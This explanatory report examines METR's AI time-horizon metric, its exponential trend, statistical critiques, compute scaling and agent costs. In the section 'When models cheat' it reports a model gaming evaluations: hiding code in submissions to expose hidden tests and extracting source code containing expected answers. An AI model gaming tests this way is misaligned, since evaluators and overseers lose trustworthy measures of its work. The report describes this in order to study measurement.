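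The derivation by Mertens and colleagues treats a task as a chain of critical steps. The slope equals −γ/σ, where γ describes how quickly the number of critical steps grows with a task's length, and σ describes how much the number of steps a model completes before failing varies from case to case. They attribute differences in slope to γ, but the regression estimates only the ratio, so differences in σ could also explain them. If critical steps grew in proportion to task length, the number of steps completed before failing would have to span about eight powers of ten across the middle half of cases, compared with two for METR's data. That is hard to believe, so the longer tasks in the survey probably don't contain many more critical steps than the shorter ones.

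The survey's design may explain this. GPT-5 wrote each task as a self-contained description of about 150 words, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening files, using software or asking anyone a question. Those activities may account for much of the time a week-long job takes. If errors also accumulate there, agents doing the whole job would show a steeper decline with task length than the survey found.

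## How task length is measured and what the trend shows

Success falls much faster with task length on METR's tasks than in the workplace survey. METR's tasks also provide the best-known evidence that AI's abilities are growing exponentially. On these tasks, the time horizon has lengthened from about two seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026. METR calculates these figures by fitting a curve to passes and failures, so they are only as reliable as the tasks and the curve.

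### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 automatically scored tasks. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a developer one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others come from the HCAST collection and take one minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a program that does it. The last seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark.

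METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the length instead.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve in which success falls as the logarithm of human time rises:

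S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β says how steeply success falls with length. METR looks for the h and β that make the model's actual results most likely. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate s:

t = h·(1/s − 1)^(1/β)

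The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent doesn't have a 50% chance on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

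### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table includes four of those models and Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February.

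| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon doubled nearly eight times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months. That is faster than the long-run trend, and the fitted doubling times also get shorter when the fits exclude the early models.

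| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. They lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

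The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* interprets the update as growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Like Sourbut, it expects growth to slow, starting in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

In March 2026 METR also fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting software, a penalty that made every curve too flat and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The fix lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and the table's figure for Opus 4.6 already includes it. A 20% cut is a third of one doubling, so it makes little difference to a trend that spans more than a dozen doublings.

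In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this already felt much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

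### Does the method produce the exponential?

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, argues that the logistic fit produces the exponential trend almost automatically. The post rebuilds the trend from each model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, with β fixed at 0.7. The horizons still grew exponentially without any information about which tasks each model had passed.

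The original tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a range of about 17 doublings. If they are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and a model passes every task shorter than its horizon and fails every longer one, then each doubling of the horizon adds one seventeenth of the tasks, or about six percentage points, to the model's score. So if scores rise by six points every few months, the horizon doubles just as often.

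The real scores come close to this. A commenter on the post pointed out that o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, while their horizons on the original tasks were about 1.6, 2.3 and 4.8 hours. A critic could describe that year's progress as a gain of nine points, even though the horizon roughly tripled.

So the post is right that the horizon adds little information to the score once the task lengths are known. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* relies on this to estimate horizons for some benchmarks from overall scores alone. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gives a horizon within 25% of the full method's.

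But this doesn't show that the trend is an artefact. A METR employee replied that the exponential requires both task lengths spread across a logarithmic scale, which METR chose, and scores that rise at a steady rate, which is a fact about the models. If scores had stalled for a year, the horizon would have stalled too.

The trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve either. The same employee fitted straight lines against log time and still got an exponential trend. Another reader used local regression, which estimates success at each length mainly from tasks of similar length, and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to half, and it has moved from seconds to hours. Adding a hundred week-long tasks would lower every model's score but shouldn't move the horizon much.

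The method depends on the time a task takes humans being a reasonable guide to how hard it is for AI. In the original paper, the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. When a commenter left out the shortest tasks, the figure fell to 51%. Part of that drop is inevitable because the range of lengths is narrower, but about half the variation in success among the longer tasks comes from something other than length.

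The post's other objections are stronger. Most of the progress in 2025 was on tasks lasting one to four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 of these. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, and none of the six or so lasting two to four hours. The fitted curve therefore gave it a horizon of 59 minutes, which one or two more successes would have lengthened considerably.

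HCAST's task descriptions are also public, and many of the tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. AI companies train their models on such work for their own reasons, so horizons could grow faster on METR's tasks than on others. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, accepts much of this in a note for METR on the measure's limitations. He says any task that software can grade could also be used for training, which makes it hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overstate performance in real work.

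### Running out of long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. Within weeks of the expansion, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. When a model solves many of the hardest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit, so the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours.

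The estimate is also sensitive to the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways, including these:

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |
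| Use only the private tasks and correct for errors | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, strangely, giving the model extra successes shortens its horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model does fail a few, the fitted curve becomes flatter and falls to 50% at a longer task length, so removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

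Task lengths are uncertain because even skilled people vary a lot in how long they take. METR found that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest-seeming tasks are probably overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length is overestimated. METR corrects for this but calls the correction very uncertain.

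The drop on private tasks is mostly due to the public RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them. METR suspects the difference just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

These errors matter much less for the long-run trend than for the latest point. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were six hours instead of 12, it would be one doubling lower, a difference of three to seven months of progress. That would barely change the trend since 2019, but it could change whether progress appears to have sped up in the past year. Lee (2026) makes this point about the apparent jump with Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has warned that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

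Even obviously different models can be hard to separate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. A Bayesian reanalysis concludes, as its title says, that *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. This matters for forecasts. Kwa notes that in one prominent model of AI timelines, changing the assumed rate at which doublings speed up or slow down can shift the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to settle that rate.

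### When models cheat

Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a bug or breaking the rules. METR searches for such runs with keywords and AI models, and several people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. This process became much harder with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested with the same software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

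The horizon then depended mainly on how METR treated those runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270, none of which METR considers reliable. Only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, so a few disputed passes can change the result greatly. METR also says its instructions to a model may affect how often the model cheats.

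By September 2026, METR (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still follow an exponential trend.

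### Horizons at 80% and 99%

In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The formula implies equal doubling times if β stays the same from one model to the next, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. Kwa warns in a note that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because METR fits only two numbers per model. Improvement on very long tasks can flatten a model's fitted curve and so lower its 80% horizon.

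Errors in the method also affect the 80% and 50% figures differently. The alternative curves METR tried lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% but raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, the standard method gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

METR doesn't report 99% horizons. For a model with a one-hour 50% horizon and β = 1, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, but a Weibull curve gives a very different answer. Kwa estimates that measuring it directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each range of lengths, and a model at exactly 99% would fail only about three of them. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks would have to be faulty, because if 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score 99% and every 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but this is an assumption.

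### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, so the trend isn't limited to METR's own tasks. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap means computer use is nearly two years behind.

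The task length that Tesla's self-driving software can handle grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR estimated this differently, from how long the software drives between failures. No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential, although METR warns that researchers may build benchmarks mainly where they expect rapid progress. Many of the benchmarks also lack measurements of how long the tasks take humans.

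A time horizon makes no sense for some work. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores would put its horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, but only because a question about a long video often takes no more steps to answer than one about a short clip. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job barely predicted whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and Kwa doesn't know why it predicted so little.

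### Why an hour-long horizon doesn't automate an hour of work

When the best AI models had a time horizon of about an hour, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less time. Ho's explanation was partly that METR's tasks are nearly all about software, and a different choice of tasks could have given absurd results. For example, a similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. He added that many jobs need success rates of 95% or more, and horizons are much shorter at those rates.

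His third reason is missing context. A reply about a possible job may depend on an earlier conversation, the sender's calendar and what the sender wants from a career. An AI model could write the email in seconds but lacks the information needed to decide what it should say. Providing that information might mean recording people's conversations, which would raise privacy problems. Ho still accepts that METR found exponential improvement on the kinds of tasks that software benchmarks usually include.

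In METR's own data, how long a task takes depends heavily on how well the person knows the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code to fix the same problems. A task that METR counts as two hours long might therefore take an experienced maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

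Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources, although they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October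 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

A rough calculation suggests that how fast the time horizon of OpenAI's agents is growing depends on the success rate used. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of OpenAI's two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves barely changed, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points per curve are weak evidence, especially for the 80% figures, which lie well outside the range of the data. But if the pattern is real, OpenAI's agents are getting better at long tasks about as fast as METR's trend implies, while the length of the tasks its researchers can delegate with some confidence has barely increased.

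## How task length grows with compute, and what each doubling costs

METR's chart plots the time horizon against release dates. Over those years, developers greatly increased training compute and improved their algorithms, so the chart alone can't show how much compute it takes to double the horizon. Forecasts depend on this number, because compute can't grow fourfold a year forever. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated it with a short economic derivation and a small test on public models.

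### Why the horizon might grow in proportion to compute

The derivation assumes that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is the training compute C multiplied by A, the gain from better algorithms. Let η (eta) be the elasticity of the horizon to effective compute, the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so

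growth of Y = η·(growth of C + growth of A)

These are continuous growth rates, so compute that quadruples every year grows at ln 4, or 1.39 a year.

For A, Whitfill and colleagues borrow a rule from the economics of research, in which algorithmic progress depends on X, the compute that developers spend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ)·X^λ

Here λ says how much additional experiments help, and φ says how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to X^λ/A^φ. If X^λ rises faster than A^φ, algorithmic progress speeds up until the two rise together. From then on, A grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of X. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's compute, then

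growth of Y = η·(1 + λ/φ)·(growth of total compute)

If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would therefore grow half as fast, and its doubling time would rise from seven months to 14.

OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Under this model, η must therefore be constant, which makes the horizon a power law in effective compute. But the two steady trends are weak evidence that compute drives the horizon, because any other input that grew steadily over those years would fit equally well.

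### The test on Llama and Qwen

A better test holds the algorithms fixed and changes only the compute. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers trained several sizes in nearly the same way. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute.

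They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of horizon against the logarithm of compute, giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but the same slope. The shared slope explained 91% of the variation within combinations.

The points did level off somewhat at the top. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the model with 8 billion parameters saw about 50 times as much text per parameter as the one with 405 billion. A small model trained on that much text uses more compute than it needs to reach its loss. The team therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. The fit improved to 95%, with an elasticity of about 0.454.

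At that elasticity, ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon (10^0.454), and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute (2^(1/0.454)). The doublings below assume a model that starts with a one-hour horizon and keeps the same algorithms.

| Horizon | Training compute | Extra compute per hour gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | |
| 2 hours | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 hours | 21 | 8 |
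| 8 hours | 98 | 19 |
| 16 hours | 450 | 44 |

The horizon doubles each time compute increases by a factor of 4.6, so it grows exponentially with the logarithm of compute. If compute grows exponentially over time, the horizon does too. Returns still diminish relative to compute itself, because an hour gained between 8 and 16 hours takes, on average, 12 times as much compute as the hour gained between one and two.

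The 30 points are weaker evidence than they look. They come from far fewer than 30 models, because each model appears once for each benchmark. Both families also date from 2024, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents. Whitfill and colleagues say the results are consistent with their theory but not decisive, since they come from only two families and show some levelling off.

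When the team let the elasticity fall as compute grew, the fit improved again, to 97%, and the best estimate was that the elasticity does fall. This is only weak evidence, because an extra adjustable number always improves a fit a little. If the elasticity does fall, later doublings of task length will take more than 4.6 times the compute.

### Why the horizon grows faster than the loss curve implies

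If the horizon grew in inverse proportion to reducible loss, its elasticity would equal κ, which is 0.15 under the original Chinchilla fit and 0.18 under the later one. The measured value is two and a half to three times as large. This comparison follows from the exponents, but Whitfill and colleagues don't make it. The table also includes the two more favourable cases from the step-horizon formulas: the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a model that gets better at repairing its errors.

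| Assumption | Elasticity | Horizon with 10× the compute | Compute to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate falls with reducible loss | 0.15 to 0.18 | 1.4 to 1.5× | 49 to 90× |
| The same, with Weibull k = 0.6 | 0.26 to 0.30 | 1.8 to 2.0× | 10 to 15× |
| Error rate and unrepaired share both fall with reducible loss | 0.31 to 0.36 | 2.0 to 2.3× | 7 to 10× |
| Measured on Llama and Qwen | 0.454 | 2.8× | 4.6× |

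The elasticity in the Weibull row is a high estimate, since k below 1 may come only from mixing easy and hard tasks. A higher k would also lower it. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator of agent costs, uses k values from 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and at 0.9 the elasticity would be no more than 0.20.

Better agent software and more practice on software tasks help explain why METR's horizons lengthen over the years, but they can't explain this gap, because they hardly differ between a small and a large model of the same family. The elasticity must reach 0.454 because of something else that changes with scale, or because of how it was measured.

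Loss on the decisive tokens may fall faster than average loss. Its exponent would need to be about 0.45, which is plausible if work relies on rare skills much less than text does. Larger models may also recover from more of their mistakes, but recovery probably matters less here because some of the inferred horizons come from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions where a model has little chance to notice a failed attempt and start again.

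The measured elasticity could also be wrong. Under METR's curve, the log-odds of success on a task of length t are β·ln(h/t), where h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls with task length. If ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 1, the horizon grows 2.7-fold when β is 1 and 5.3-fold when β is 0.6. An error in β therefore causes an error in any elasticity based on horizons inferred from benchmark scores. Faster improvement on decisive tokens seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has measured it directly, and 30 mostly inferred points can't rule out a true elasticity nearer 0.3.

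### Separating compute from better algorithms

The elasticity gives a check on the calendar trend. With η = 0.454 and effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the horizon would double every 7.4 months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven months. The estimate of algorithmic progress used here comes from studies of loss, not of horizons, so the two figures didn't have to agree. Compute accounts for 56% of the growth in this calculation and algorithms for 44%.

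Whitfill and colleagues also work backwards from the horizon's growth rate to estimate algorithmic progress. They divide that rate by the elasticity and subtract the growth rate of compute, which gives about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. They consider it an advantage that this estimate includes improvements made after pre-training, which loss-based estimates leave out.

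However, the 3.5-fold figure was calculated from the growth in horizons, so using it to explain that growth would be circular. Any error in the elasticity also carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress. If horizons double every seven months and compute grows fourfold a year, an elasticity of 0.30 would imply that algorithms improve about 13-fold a year, and 0.18 would imply about 180-fold.

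Independent estimates don't narrow this down much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, partly because one number has to cover two kinds of improvement. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. A method that halves the compute needed for an old task may not help with a task that no model can finish.

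The faster recent trend is harder to explain with a constant elasticity. Effective compute would have to grow almost a hundredfold a year for the horizon to double every four months. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may have raised horizons more per unit of compute than the pre-training behind Llama and Qwen did.

### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The formula then predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows.

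Given the levelling-off, returns to compute may also be diminishing faster than a power law. If so, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would come seven years late instead of two.

These forecasts depend on algorithmic progress slowing along with compute. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless, halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to just under ten months instead of 14. Whitfill and colleagues found that adding human researchers to the model as a second source of progress made little difference, since halving compute growth still lowered the horizon's growth by about 45%. But their main model assumes that AI systems won't do enough research to keep progress accelerating without more compute, and this assumption matters a great deal.

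Compute that stops growing altogether is a different matter from compute that grows more slowly. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, treats the compute that developers spend over the years as one accumulating total. Starting from one year's worth, after t years the total has grown by a factor of

1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ·ln 2)

where γ is the number of times efficiency doubles each year. Lu applies this to loss, but it can equally be combined with the elasticity of the horizon. If efficiency never improves and the yearly budget stays flat, the first doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 years and the second another 17. If efficiency doubles every six months, the first takes about a year and a quarter and each later one a little over a year.

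### Whether later doublings could get easier

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially. In its *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), it argues that AI systems will at some point outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, and exponential growth can't reach infinity in a finite time.

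A small change in how quickly doubling times shrink can greatly change the total time that many doublings take. If the next doubling takes seven months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 7/0.1 = 70 months. If each takes 5% less time, they take 140 months, and if the doubling time stays constant, the total time is infinite. This arithmetic explains Kwa's complaint that this one setting can move the group's forecast for the automated programmer by two decades.

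A reader of AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligent AI is a finite system, so its time horizon might pass 1,000 and then 10,000 years but would always be finite. The group agreed that exponentials are much more common in general, but said METR's trend is a special case.

The objection isn't decisive, because a horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, and even a finite machine would have no such length if its success never fell that low. But the group's own argument also has a gap. In METR's data, people's success also declines with task length, so an AI system whose success declined more slowly could beat people at every length and still have a finite horizon. The group acknowledges that the argument depends on how one interprets horizon lengths.

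A better argument is based on error recovery. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* claims that successive doublings are already getting easier on software tasks with easily checked results. An AI agent that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can in principle keep working on a task indefinitely. The step-horizon formula with repairs gives the same result, since the horizon goes to infinity as the repaired share of errors approaches 100%, even if the model makes as many errors as before.

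Recovery's effect on the horizon depends on whether the unrepaired share of mistakes reaches zero at some finite level of capability or keeps shrinking without getting there. If it shrinks as a power of compute, recovery raises the elasticity, but the horizon remains a power law in compute and an exponential in time. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as a deleted file with no backup, and others can't be seen, such as a misunderstanding of what the client wanted. Reaching zero is therefore more plausible for software with a thorough set of tests than for most work. Results from Llama and Qwen point towards harder doublings, but those models were weak agents, so they provide little evidence about recovery.

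Horizons could also accelerate because AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project models this effect separately, along with the opposite effect of slower growth in compute and staff. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that the original model contained outright errors. Fixing these and other problems moved one author's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The December 2025 model puts it in 2032, mainly because it predicts less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

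METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows that rapid progress doesn't require time horizons that grow faster than exponentially. Kwa's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that the share of research tasks AI can do follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute, and that people do the remaining tasks. In the median simulation, 99% of AI research is automated in 2032, though Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and puts little weight on the date.

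Tadepalli asks whether such a loop could sustain itself with no growth in compute or staff. He finds that capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough. Efficient AI still can't help with tasks it is unable to do, and if AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed supply of compute leaves less for each one. The loop takes off in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency is usually the tighter limit, and uncertainty about its growth matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

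### The cost of running an agent for longer

The Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, training cost has roughly doubled with each seven-month doubling of the horizon. It rose less than 4.6-fold because better algorithms and cheaper hardware supplied the rest. Developers can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but someone also has to pay for computation every time an agent attempts a task.

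Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines this second cost. Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by that horizon's length in human time. If an agent spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10. METR's headline figures leave out this cost because METR lets agents use computation until their results stop improving.

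Ord read the hourly costs from a METR chart of the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. At first, extra spending lengthens the horizon more than proportionally, so the hourly cost falls. Beyond a point Ord calls the sweet spot, the hourly cost rises, and eventually more spending barely lengthens the horizon.

| Worker | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
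| Human software engineer | $120 | |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on tasks of an hour and a half |

GPT-5 cost only $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes. An attempt at one of those tasks costs about $10, compared with about $240 for a two-hour task, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. Failed attempts cost money too. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, so completing a two-hour task would cost $480, compared with $240 for the engineer.

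Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing. He expects practical uses to fall further and further behind the trend. He adds in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* that METR's horizons may keep rising partly through such spending, because they don't account for cost.

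Ord admits that the evidence is limited. It includes few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR based its price estimates for the OpenAI models on the older o1, and Ord suspects the estimates were several times too high. Those models are the expensive ones, so correcting their prices could weaken the pattern considerably.

Failures cost even more when an agent attempts tasks beyond its horizon. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with horizon T needs 2^(t/T) attempts on average to complete a task of length t. *On economics of A S I agents* compares this with the Weibull model, under which the cost rises more slowly with task length. If each attempt costs a tenth of what a person would charge, retrying is cheaper than hiring the person for tasks up to 3.3 times the horizon under a constant hazard rate, and up to 7.4 times under the Weibull model with k = 0.6.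 These figures assume that failures are harmless and easy to spot, and that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which isn't true of tasks that a model fails every time.

### Whether falling prices make up for it

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research replied that rising costs aren't a problem in themselves, since people also charge more for longer jobs. It argued for measuring the agent's cost as a fraction of the human cost. If a new model does a task twice as long for twice the money, that fraction hasn't changed, and the gain can be repeated. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but the post's graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea.

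Redwood disagrees with Ord less than it seems, because Ord's hourly cost divided by the engineer's $120 is the fraction Redwood proposes. Ord finds that this fraction rises with the horizon, though his data are doubtful. Redwood suspects that it mostly doesn't, but has no data to support this. A commenter on the post pointed out that checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons could settle the question.

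Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies differently, arguing that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly after a frontier model first reaches it. Ord compared models that were each at the frontier when they came out, so his comparison doesn't capture this decline. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. It also warns that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, and that the decline may slow.

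Epoch followed this with a larger study by Emberson and Roodman. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks, counting all the tokens it used. Costs fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one case, o3 cost $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its overall score for $0.0004 a question. Costs fell by an average of 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when models had just reached a given score, and by 32% a quarter (fivefold a year) two years later. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science questions and games, so the study doesn't show whether long agentic tasks get cheaper at the same rate. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* also notes that the measurements go back only to 2023.

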